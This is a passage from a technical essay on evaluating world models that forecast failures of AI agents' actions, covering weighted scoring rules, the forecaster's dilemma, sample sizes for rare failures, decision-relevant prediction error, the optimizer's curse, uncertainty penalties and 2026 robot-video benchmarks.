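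Merkle and Steyvers discuss a smoother alternative, the beta family of scoring rules, which Buja and colleagues had proposed. Its weight is

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1)

The ratio α/(α + β) sets the threshold that gets the most weight, and larger values of α and β concentrate the weight around it. With α at 30 and β at 90, most of the weight is near 0.25, so always forecasting 0.5 scores practically the same as always forecasting 0.85. This is harmless if every user stops at a threshold well below 0.5, but it makes the score useless for choosing between those forecasts when a user's threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.85.

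### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing the model only on actions that failed would be a simpler way to emphasise failures, but it would give a perfect score to a model that always predicts failure with certainty.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how often people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. Under that practice, a forecaster does best by always predicting a catastrophe, and a skilful forecaster looks incompetent. For example, after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. A higher court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

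Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation. An ideal forecaster had all the information available in advance about a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

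The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall scores did worse than a simpler one when only the weakest tenth of quarters was scored. For inflation, scoring only the quarters with the highest inflation made all four models seem better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter, which makes little sense.

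The effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the ideal forecaster in the simulation could predict most of the variation, it scored best even on the extreme cases. A test of only failures is therefore most misleading when failures depend on things the model can't observe, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch.

### Why weighting by outcome rewards exaggeration

A builder might instead keep all the cases but give the failures more weight. This creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an action has a true probability p of failing, the model forecasts f, and the builder multiplies the squared error by k whenever the action fails. The expected score is

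kp(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the forecast with the best expected score:

f = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The forecast with the best expected score equals the true probability of failure, p, only if the weight on failures, k, is 1. If k is 500, the best forecast for an action with a 1% chance of failing is 83%. The score is no longer proper, because a forecaster who exaggerates the risk can expect a better score than one who reports it honestly. Lerch and colleagues give the general result, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. If the weight depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to sum to 1.

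Decision loss also counts a miss 500 times as heavily as a false alarm, but it doesn't reward exaggeration. It compares the forecast with a threshold of 0.002, and an honest forecast already falls on the correct side. The exaggerated forecasts would work equally well with a threshold of 0.5, since f exceeds 0.5 exactly when p exceeds 1/501. Using them with the 0.002 threshold would apply the 500-fold weight twice.

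Choosing the test cases by some other rule doesn't solve the problem. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems on heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm in an hour. System B's developers see system A's forecast before they issue their own. If the agency scores only the hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can raise a lower forecast to 20 whenever they expect 20 to score better than A's forecast, which brings the hour into the test. If the agency scores only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9.

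Training adjusts a world model towards whatever forecasts score best, so a flaw in the scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could exploit will also distort the model, even without any intent to deceive.

### Weighting the size of the damage

Failures also differ in size, and a builder may care mostly about the worst ones. If a world model forecasts a quantity such as minutes of downtime, the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For every possible value z, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be no greater than z, then adds these scores up. The threshold-weighted version gives some values of z more weight than others:

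twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score remains proper because the weight w(z) does not depend on y.

To concentrate on outages longer than an hour, a builder would set w(z) to 1 above 60 minutes and 0 below. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that this is the same as replacing every value below 60 with 60, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. The model gets no credit for distinguishing a 5-minute outage from a 20-minute one, but the score still penalizes it for predicting a long outage that doesn't happen. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score put the extremist back in last place, at 0.575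 compared with 0.018 for the ideal forecaster.

Allen and colleagues extend the method to outcomes with several dimensions, because serious harm can come from a combination of moderate events. Their case study concerns rainfall that could cause flooding. An agent could likewise do serious damage through several commands that are each fairly harmless.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is weak when failures are very rare because, although it emphasises large damage, it still uses the Brier score at each level of damage, and the Brier score weights probabilities evenly. If every failure in the running example did the same damage, the score would be the Brier score multiplied by a constant, and forecaster 2 would again be only 8% better. This weakness may also appear in the simulation, where a forecaster that used only the long-run distribution scored 0.019 on the weighted CRPS, almost level with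 the ideal forecaster's 0.018. The ordinary CRPS separated the two clearly, at 0.57 and 0.46. Lerch and colleagues also define a version that replaces the squared term with log loss, which would suit a builder with a high cost ratio better.

Some models produce only a single number, such as the expected damage. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes for such forecasts, and Taggart found one. The method splits the squared error into two parts at a chosen level a. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the part that emphasises values above a is

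S₂(x, y) = (y − a)²·1{y ≥ a} − (x − a)²·1{x ≥ a} − 2(y − x)(x − a)·1{x ≥ a}

The rest of the squared error is the part for values below a. Each part is consistent for the mean, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true expected value.

Suppose a is 10. If the forecast is 8 and the outcome is 14, the squared error of 36 splits into 20 for the lower part and 16 for the upper. If the forecast is 14 and the outcome is 8, the squared error is still 36, but the upper part is 32. Even the part that emphasises extremes penalises false alarms, so always predicting disaster is a poor strategy.

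Suppose an agent asks a person for approval whenever the expected damage exceeds the cost of asking. The upper part is then proportional to how much more the agent loses than it would with perfect foresight, averaged over all costs of asking above a.

Taggart tested the split on 10,000 simulated outcomes. System A was more accurate below 10 and system B above it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
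| Mean squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part for values below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part for values above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The overall errors of A and B are not statistically distinguishable, but B is far better at the high end and A is far better at the low end. A single average could easily hide a similar difference between two world models.

### Whether weighting makes differences easier to detect

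A weighted score measures what the builder cares about, but it may discard useful data. Lerch and colleagues doubted that weighting helps to identify the better of two forecasts. Their main argument relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if one of two forecast distributions is the true one, the test most likely to identify it compares the probabilities that the two gave to all the data. This is essentially a comparison of unweighted log scores.

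In one of their simulations, the correct forecast was a normal distribution and the other forecast had heavier tails. Tests based on the unweighted log score detected the difference much more often than weighted tests that concentrated on the far tail. In another simulation, the true distribution had a heavy tail, and the weighted tests increasingly favoured the wrong forecast as the threshold for the tail rose. When no observations fell beyond the threshold, the forecast that gave extreme events the lower probability scored better. Likewise, in a test without failures, the world model that gave failures the lowest probability would score best.

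Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that these simulations left out the situation weighting is meant for. Someone who cares only about one region wants a forecast that does well there, even if it does badly elsewhere. In one of their simulations, the true distribution was normal, one forecast exaggerated the left tail and the other the right. Unweighted scores didn't separate them, because they were equally wrong overall. Scores weighted towards the right tail favoured the forecast that was correct there.

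They found the same pattern in 1,525 daily forecasts of the return on Deutsche Bank shares. The unweighted log score showed no significant difference between two models. A score that concentrated on the worst 30% of days significantly favoured one of them, while scores that concentrated on gains tended to favour the other.

Holzmann and Klar also proved that, among tests that use only the forecasts within the region of interest, the most powerful uses the censored likelihood score. This score treats everything outside the region as a single outcome. For a world model, it would merge all safe results into one category, then apply the log score to that category and to each kind of failure. The model would get no credit for predicting the details of a safe result, but to score well it would still have to give the right total probability to safe results.

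The main alternative, the conditional likelihood score, uses only the cases in which a failure occurred and measures how well the model predicted the kind of failure. It is proper, but it doesn't depend on the probability the model gave to failure, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent should act. *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) also favours censoring over conditioning, because censoring keeps more information. The Tinbergen Institute reports that simulations and applications to financial risk, inflation and climate data consistently supported that choice.

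The two sides answer different questions, and which question matters depends on the fourth premise of the argument. If one world model is better than another at everything, an unweighted log score will show this soonest. If limited capacity forced a trade-off, so that one model is better on ordinary outcomes and the other on failures, an unweighted score may show no difference or rank the wrong model higher. A builder who doesn't know which situation applies can compute both the weighted and unweighted scores on the same test.

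### How many failures a test needs

No choice of score can make up for a shortage of failures. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and call this the rule of three. For an agent that has run 10,000 actions without a failure, the limit is about 0.0003.

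The rule shows how hard it is to prove that a kind of action is safe enough to run unchecked. The number of trials needed, all without a failure, is about three times the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 500, the risk has to be below about 0.002, and showing this takes about 1,500 trials. At a cost ratio of 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

The same arithmetic applies to misses, except that only failures count as trials. A world model that catches all 10 failures in a test could still miss up to 26% of failures in use, at 95% confidence. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less exact for small numbers.) Showing that the model misses fewer than 10% of failures takes 29 failures without a miss, and showing fewer than 1% takes 299. At a base rate of 0.1%, a tester would have to run about 299,000 actions to find 299 failures.

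When two models are tested on the same cases, only the failures that one catches and the other misses help to show which catches more. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that caught each of these failures. With five such failures, the same model would catch all of them by chance about 6% of the time, and with six, about 3%. A test with fewer than six failures therefore cannot show, by the conventional 5% standard, that one model catches more than the other.

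Ten failures are enough to tell two models apart when the gap between their catch rates is very large. In the running example, model B catches nine of the ten and model A catches two, which would be unlikely if they were equally good at catching failures. Smaller gaps require far more failures. Suppose one model catches 90% of failures and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester needs roughly 80 failures if the better model catches every failure the other does, and roughly 200 if their misses are unrelated. At a base rate of 0.1%, collecting that many failures takes roughly 80,000 to 200,000 actions.

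Estimates of the total loss are also unreliable when failures are few. Model B's loss of 900 includes 500 for its single miss, so one more miss would have raised the loss to 1,400. Its count of 400 false alarms would typically vary by only about 20 between tests, so almost all the uncertainty about which model has the lower loss comes from a handful of failures.

Testers can reduce the work by adding known failures to a test, as long as they correct for the change in proportions. Suppose a test has 500 failures and 500 safe actions, and model B again catches 90% of the failures and flags 4% of the safe actions. It raises 450 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so 96% of its alarms are right, compared with about 2% in the running example. Counting each safe action 999 times restores the natural proportions and brings the figure back to about 2%. A proper score remains proper under this correction,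 unlike under the outcome weighting that rewards exaggeration. But the added failures also have to resemble the ones the agent will meet, and past accidents may not represent kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

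## Which prediction errors change a plan

A planning agent usually chooses among several candidate actions, rather than only deciding whether to run or stop a single one. It predicts the result of each candidate, gives each prediction a value and picks the action with the highest value. A prediction error does harm only if it changes which action the agent picks.

Suppose an agent can update a live database in two ways. The risky way gains 10 if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails, while the cautious way always gains 1. If p is the probability of failure, the risky way has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p. It beats the cautious way when p is below 9/1,010, or about 0.0089. The stopping formula gives the same threshold. Avoiding the risky way when it would have worked forgoes 9, and taking it when it fails leaves the agent 1,001 worse off than the cautious way would,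 so the threshold is 9/(9 + 1,001).

If the true probability of failure is 0.010, the risky option is worth −0.1, so the agent should be cautious. The table shows what happens under three forecasts.

| Forecast of failure | Error | Predicted value of the risky way | Choice | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.002 | 1.92 | Risky | 1.1 |
| 0.012 | 0.002 | −2.12 | Cautious | 0 |
| 0.200 | 0.190 | −192 | Cautious | 0 |

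The third forecast is 95 times as far from the truth as the first, but it leads to the right choice.

### How prediction errors add up

Most plans have several steps, and a model can be wrong at each of them. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for the gap between a plan's true return, meaning its expected total reward, and the return that the model predicts:

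J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σₜ E[ r − r̂ + (P − P̂)V̂ₜ₊₁ ]

J(π) is the true return of plan π, and Ĵ(π) is its predicted return. At each step t, r and r̂ are the true and predicted rewards, and P and P̂ are the true and predicted distributions of the next state. V̂ₜ₊₁ is the value the model assigns to continuing the plan from the next state. (P − P̂)V̂ₜ₊₁ is the average of that value under the true distribution minus its average under the predicted one. The expectation E is over the states and actions that would occur if the plan were carried out in reality.

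The error in a plan's predicted return is the sum of the reward errors and transition errors along the plan's real path, with each transition error weighted by how much the possible outcomes differ in value. In the database example, the model predicts the rewards correctly but shifts a probability of 0.002 from failure to success. The two outcomes differ in value by 1,010, so the model overestimates the return by 2.02, predicting 1.92 when the true return is −0.1.

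Errors about states the plan never reaches add nothing to this sum, and neither does confusing two states of equal value, such as two wordings of the same confirmation message. A small error in the predicted probability of failure can add a lot because failure is worth so much less than success.

But the weights come from the model's own values. If a model predicts that a command will delete customer records but doesn't penalize the deletion, the transition error gets little weight and the loss appears later as a reward error. The formula is still exact, but a builder who uses the model's values to decide which transitions matter could overlook the deletion.

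Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap by ignoring the direction of each error:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Σₜ E[ |r − r̂| + span(V̂ₜ₊₁) · TV(P, P̂) ]

The span is the difference between the highest and lowest values the model assigns to any next state. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the database example, the limit is 1,010 × 0.002, which equals the true gap. For longer plans, the limit is usually looser. If the transition error is the same at every step, its contribution to the limit grows with H(H − 1)/2, where H is the number of steps, because one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. That factor is 45 for ten steps and 4,950 for a hundred.

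A similar limit, the simulation lemma, is the standard justification for training world models to be accurate everywhere. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version in which the gap between predicted and actual return depends on the square root of the model's average error. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, keeping that gap below 1% of the highest possible return requires an average error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, below about 0.000000005. The plan must also stay on the kind of path that produced the training data. The lemma therefore guarantees very little about an ordinary imperfect model.

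### Reversed rankings and harmless errors

Zhu and colleagues use two constructed examples to prove that accurate predictions don't guarantee the right decision. In the first, one action succeeds half the time and another slightly less often, but the model slightly overestimates the second action and ranks it first. For example, if the true chances are 50% and 49.95%, a forecast of 50.05% for the second action is enough to reverse the ranking. The same construction works with an arbitrarily small error.

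In the second example, the next state has two features, and only one of them affects the reward. The model always predicts that feature correctly and the other incorrectly. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the model assigns zero probability to every next state that occurs. Yet it computes the exact value of every plan. A terminal model that predicted every result correctly but always printed the wrong timestamp would be similar.

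The first example shows only a minor error, because the reversed actions are almost equally good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its definition counts even reversals that make little difference. The paper calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the opposite. It proves that when policies can change from step to step, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. When the paper allows small reversals, it can guarantee safety for plans that look only a limited number of steps ahead.

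The loss from a wrong choice depends on the errors at just two candidates, the best one and the chosen one. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, uses a limit of this kind. If V is true value and V̂ is predicted value, then

V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)]

This holds because the agent picked the candidate with the highest predicted value. The first bracket is positive when the model underestimates the best candidate, and the second is positive when it overestimates the chosen one.

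In the database example, the agent loses at most 9 by underestimating the risky way, because it gains 1 instead of 10, but it can lose 1,001 by overestimating it. When failures lose far more than successes gain, almost all the severe losses come from optimism, the tendency to predict success for actions that fail.

### Errors that all candidates share

If a model overestimates every candidate plan's score by the same amount, the agent still picks the right plan. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how often better predictions lead to a better choice of plan. Their models plan simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target, by predicting a compressed representation of future camera images. For each situation, the researchers ran 128 candidate plans in the simulator. Different models then chose among those same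 plans, so any difference in their choices could come only from their predictions.

Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but significantly improved the choices in only seven. Two combinations had the same 23% drop in error but different results. In the block-pushing task, the new choices closed half of the gap between the original choices and those made with the true outcomes. In the cube-moving task, 80% of the choices changed, but only 13% improved, while 16% got worse.

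Lu and colleagues isolate the part of the error that can change the order of the candidates. If c is a candidate's true cost and ĉ its predicted cost, they rescale and shift all the predicted costs together to match the true ones as closely as possible. The largest remaining mismatch is the decision-relevant residual:

DRR = min over a > 0 and b of maxₖ |aĉₖ + b − cₖ|

The chosen candidate's cost can exceed the best candidate's by at most twice this residual. Across the 18 combinations, reductions in a version of the residual correlated with improvements in choice at 0.82, compared with 0.61 for ordinary prediction error. Average accuracy was therefore a fairly good guide, though clearly a worse one than the residual.

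Like AUROC, the residual ignores the overall level of risk, so it is a poor measure when the agent can also do nothing. Suppose two risky updates have true failure probabilities of 0.012 and 0.014, and the model forecasts 0.002 and 0.004. It ranks them correctly and underestimates both by 0.010. But the agent would run the first, expecting a gain of about 8, when the cautious way is better than either. The value of stopping doesn't come from the world model, so an error shared by all the risky candidates can still cause a failure.

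### Why planners find optimistic errors

Random errors also become more dangerous as an agent considers more plans. Suppose the agent has ten risky ways to update the database, each with a true failure probability of 0.010. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.002. The agent wrongly chooses a risky update if the estimated failure probability falls below 0.0089. This would happen about 29% of the time if the agent considered only one risky update, and about 97% of the time if it considered all ten.

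The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.0069. An agent that picks that candidate expects to gain 3.0 but loses 0.1 on average. Only the number of candidates has changed, and the model's average error is no larger than before.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If several options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that picking the highest of several unbiased estimates never leads to underestimation on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the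 estimates are unbiased.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2006 paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised to 0.54. Errors shared by all the options reduce the effect because they don't change which option looks best.

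Smith and Winkler recommend combining the estimates with prior knowledge. If the agent knows that nearly all updates like these have a failure rate of about 1%, it should move an estimate of 0.0069 most of the way back to 0.010. With the right prior, the adjusted estimates are calibrated and the optimizer's curse disappears. Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probability distributions may be hard to find. Estimates that are calibrated on ordinary cases may also be miscalibrated for the unusual plans that a search finds.

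*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) gives an example of that failure in robots whose planners use learned scores as rewards. One scorer for a drawer task had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's proposed plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true reward. Another scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A test on ordinary data would not have shown either result. These were reward errors, but a world model's transition errors enter the predicted return in the same way.

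Lu and colleagues found that adding candidates helped much less when their models predicted the outcomes than when the true outcomes were known. They then averaged the scores from three separately trained copies of a model and penalized disagreement between them. This raised success on the block-pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%, while giving a single copy three times as many candidates produced only 89.3%. Averaging cancels some of the random errors that would otherwise inflate the selected candidates' scores, but it can't remove overestimates that all the copies share.

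A planner's optimism can come from its value estimates as well as from search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners that used the same world models. All of them overestimated their returns by about 2, and for ten-step plans the average overestimate ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. Some optimism was expected because the training method made the value estimates lean towards the better outcomes in the data. The paper found no evidence that combining gradient-based search with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

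### Fitting the model to its decisions

In 2020 Lambert and colleagues gave the name "objective mismatch" to training a model to predict the next step and then using it to pursue reward. To show that a model can predict well but plan badly, they altered one used to balance a pole on a cart. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making its predictions less likely to be right. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

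Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but the method requires the builder to know a good path beforehand. Other methods use the value of outcomes to decide which errors matter.

Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had proposed one such method, value-aware model learning, in 2017. In its simplest form, the model minimises

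E[ ((P − P̂)V)² ]

where V is an estimate of the value of the next state. This is the square of the transition term in the formula from Zhu and colleagues, with a separate estimate in place of the model's own values. Training under this loss penalises confusion between a deleted database and an intact one, but not between two wordings of the same message.

A related idea is value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues developed in 2020. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if the agent gets the same result from either model when it updates its estimate of a policy's value. Such a model does not have to reproduce what the world looks like. MuZero, a system from DeepMind, planned in Go and chess with a model that predicted rewards, values and good moves but not the board. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers on remedies for objective mismatch,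 and value equivalence was the most common approach.

Both methods depend on good estimates of value. If the data contain no examples of deleted databases, the value estimate may rate deletion as harmless, and training then won't push the model to predict its effects accurately. The estimates are also specific to a particular goal, so a model trained for one task may lack information that another task needs.

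Decision-focused learning is the most direct approach, because it trains a model on the quality of the resulting decisions. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describe its usual loss, called regret:

regret = f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c)

Here c stands for the true costs and ĉ for the predicted ones. The best decision for costs c is x*(c), and f(x, c) is the cost of decision x when the costs are c. Regret is the extra cost of deciding with the predicted costs instead of the true ones. In the database example, with the true risk known to be 0.010, a forecast of 0.008 has a regret of 1.1 and a forecast of 0.200 has none.

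But regret is difficult to train on. Raising the forecast from 0.008 to 0.0085 leaves regret at 1.1, and regret drops to zero only when the forecast crosses 0.0089. Neural networks learn from gradual improvements, so builders usually replace regret with a smoother approximation. Regret is also hard to calculate for risky actions, because if the agent stops an action, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. The builder then has to estimate the missing outcome to calculate the regret.

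Liu (2026), in a tutorial also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates the method with a choice between two roads. One always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a number x. An ordinary regression fits the data well but puts the switch between roads at x = 4, when it should be near x = 1. A line that fits much worse puts the switch in about the right place. Liu recommends collecting more data near the correct switching point, because observations far from it improve the fit without changing any decisions. A builder of a world model could similarly collect more examples of actions whose risk is close to the stopping threshold.

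Researchers can choose from many approximations to regret, but Liu reports that theoretical guarantees exist for only a small class of problems. Regret also discards much of the information in the data. For example, at a threshold of 0.0089, it doesn't distinguish a forecast of 0.01 from one of 0.5. This loss of information helps explain why ordinary training often does better when the model can match reality.

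### Uncertainty as a stand-in for danger

Builders often penalise plans that the world model is uncertain about instead of predicting failures directly. They commonly measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this practice on a simulated robot that had to cross a 10-metre-wide arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with beams of light.

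Wang first compared four world models with the same planner.

| World model | Squared error | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics with a learned correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Learned network without physics | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

The three single models planned about equally well, with average rewards within 1 of each other, although their squared errors varied by a factor of two. That margin is fairly generous, since 1 is about a quarter of the typical range of rewards. The ensemble planned much worse despite having the second-lowest error.

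The planner's design explains part of this result. Without an added risk term, it scored each plan mainly by how close to its goal the robot would end up, and predicted collisions did not count against a plan. A model could therefore predict obstacles better without improving the plans. The experiment shows that accurate predictions are of little use when the planner ignores them, but it is weaker evidence that better world models don't help.

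Wang then held the model and the planner fixed and added four different risk terms. One was the model's uncertainty, and another was a small network trained on past collisions to predict whether an action would cause one. The other two were the predicted time until an obstacle came too close and the smallest distance to an obstacle along the plan. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

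| Weight on risk | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The increase is only 16 episodes, so its exact size is unreliable, but the penalty clearly did much worse than the alternatives. Uncertainty identified collisions with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the learned predictor and 1.00 for distance.

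The robot's uncertainty was highest in open areas where the model had little data. Moving obstacles were fairly predictable once the robot had seen them, so uncertainty was low near them. The uncertainty penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and towards the obstacles. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and it was slightly negative near moving obstacles.

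The distance signal had an unusual advantage because it used the obstacles' measured positions, and a collision is by definition a distance that is too small. An agent that edits files has no comparable sensor for whether a colleague still needs a file. The learned predictor is a more relevant comparison, and it cut collisions by almost half without changing the world model. But collisions occurred in 26% of episodes, so it had many more failures to learn from than a predictor of rare disasters would have.

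Wang also tried to train the world model to rank plans correctly. When the training rankings came from the model's own predictions, the model learned to predict the same result for every action. When they came from the simulator, its squared error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the action it ranked first still differed from the best one 94% of the time. Wang blames hidden information, such as the movement of obstacles that the robot can't see, which training a model for decisions can't supply.

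In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another way uncertainty estimates can mislead. They used four simulated control tasks to study a common type of world model that predicts in a compressed internal representation. Long predictions that started from an unfamiliar state tended to drift back to situations common in training. The models' disagreement then shrank, though the predictions were still far from reality. When the familiar situations had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. Some of this evidence comes from visual inspection, but it suggests that low uncertainty can accompany the optimistic predictions that cause misses.

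A model's uncertainty about an action's outcome doesn't measure the danger, which depends on what could happen and how much harm it would do. A model can be certain that a command will delete a database, and an agent that considers only uncertainty would run it. An uncertainty penalty may still be useful alongside a prediction of failure, but Wang's comparison didn't test that combination. Wang limits the conclusion to settings with hidden information and sudden losses, and says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the agent can observe everything and losses change smoothly. Many risky software actions involve both hidden information and sudden losses.

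### Comparing the advantage with the error

Uncertainty is more useful when an agent compares it with what it stands to gain. Zhu and colleagues propose that an agent should follow a world model's suggestion only if

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the suggested action's predicted advantage over the agent's original action, B is a limit on the world model's error in that comparison, and ξ allows for error in estimating S. If a suggestion looks promising but fails the test, the agent keeps its original action and gathers more evidence.

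In the database example, a forecast failure probability of 0.008 gives the risky way an advantage of 0.92. Each error of 0.001 in that probability changes the risky way's value by about 1, so the agent should trust the forecast only if it is accurate to within about 0.0009. Confirming a failure rate of 0.008 that precisely with 95% confidence would take roughly 26,000 trials. That number grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples it. If the action were much safer, about 340 trials without a failure would put the risk below the break-even point of 0.0089.

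In small simulated worlds, this rule reduced harmful uses of the world model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on three sets of software tasks in which an agent has to call the right function with the right arguments. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and the world model Qwen-AgentWorld suggested changes to its actions. The agent succeeded on 63% of tasks by itself and on 51% when it accepted every suggestion. Deciding when to rely on the world model with a rule based on confidence raised success to 69%, and deciding by comparing the advantage with the error raised it to 92%.

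*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a related test for a whole planner. The test certifies a world model only if no policy of always taking the same action appears to do better than the planner by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for model error and gaps in the data. The builder could include always stopping as one of these policies.

These tests depend on accurate estimates of error. Zhu and colleagues estimate B from past requests and assume that future ones will be similar. If the past requests include no deleted databases, B may be far too small for a command that deletes one. A wrong function call on a benchmark is also a much milder and more common failure than the loss of a company's data. An agent can use the rule to determine how much error it can tolerate, but a builder still needs examples of failures to measure the error.

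## Whether current world models predict failures

Three benchmarks from 2026 test how well world models predict failures. Two of them evaluate models that predict video of a robot at work, and those models often get failures wrong. The third evaluates language models that predict the output of software. These models predict error messages fairly well, but the benchmark has few cases in which a command seems to work but does damage.

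### Failing actions made from successful ones

*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns successful robot actions into failing ones. It takes recordings of tasks such as putting an apple in a crate, keeps the opening image, and alters the recorded joint commands in one of six ways: halving the grip, releasing the object in mid-carry, opening the hand too early, making the arms wobble, bending the wrists by about 46 degrees, or making the arm overshoot. A world model that follows the altered commands should show the apple falling or never leaving the table.

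They define a model's optimism bias as

OB = E[Y(predicted video)], taken over actions that truly fail

where Y is 1 if the video shows the task completed and 0 if it doesn't. This is the share of failures that the model misses. The benchmark reports 1 − OB, the share of failures that the model preserves. The table gives the results for all 12 configurations, along with how often each model showed the task completed when the action was a normal one.

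| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Joint commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Joint commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Joint commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Joint commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Joint commands | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Joint commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Sentence | 76% | 30.8% |
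| Wan 2.1 | Sentence | 58% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | Sentence | 92% | 56.4% |
| Happy Horse | Sentence | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Sentence | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Sentence | 100% | 35.9% |

Here 2B and 14B mean 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, and GR1 marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

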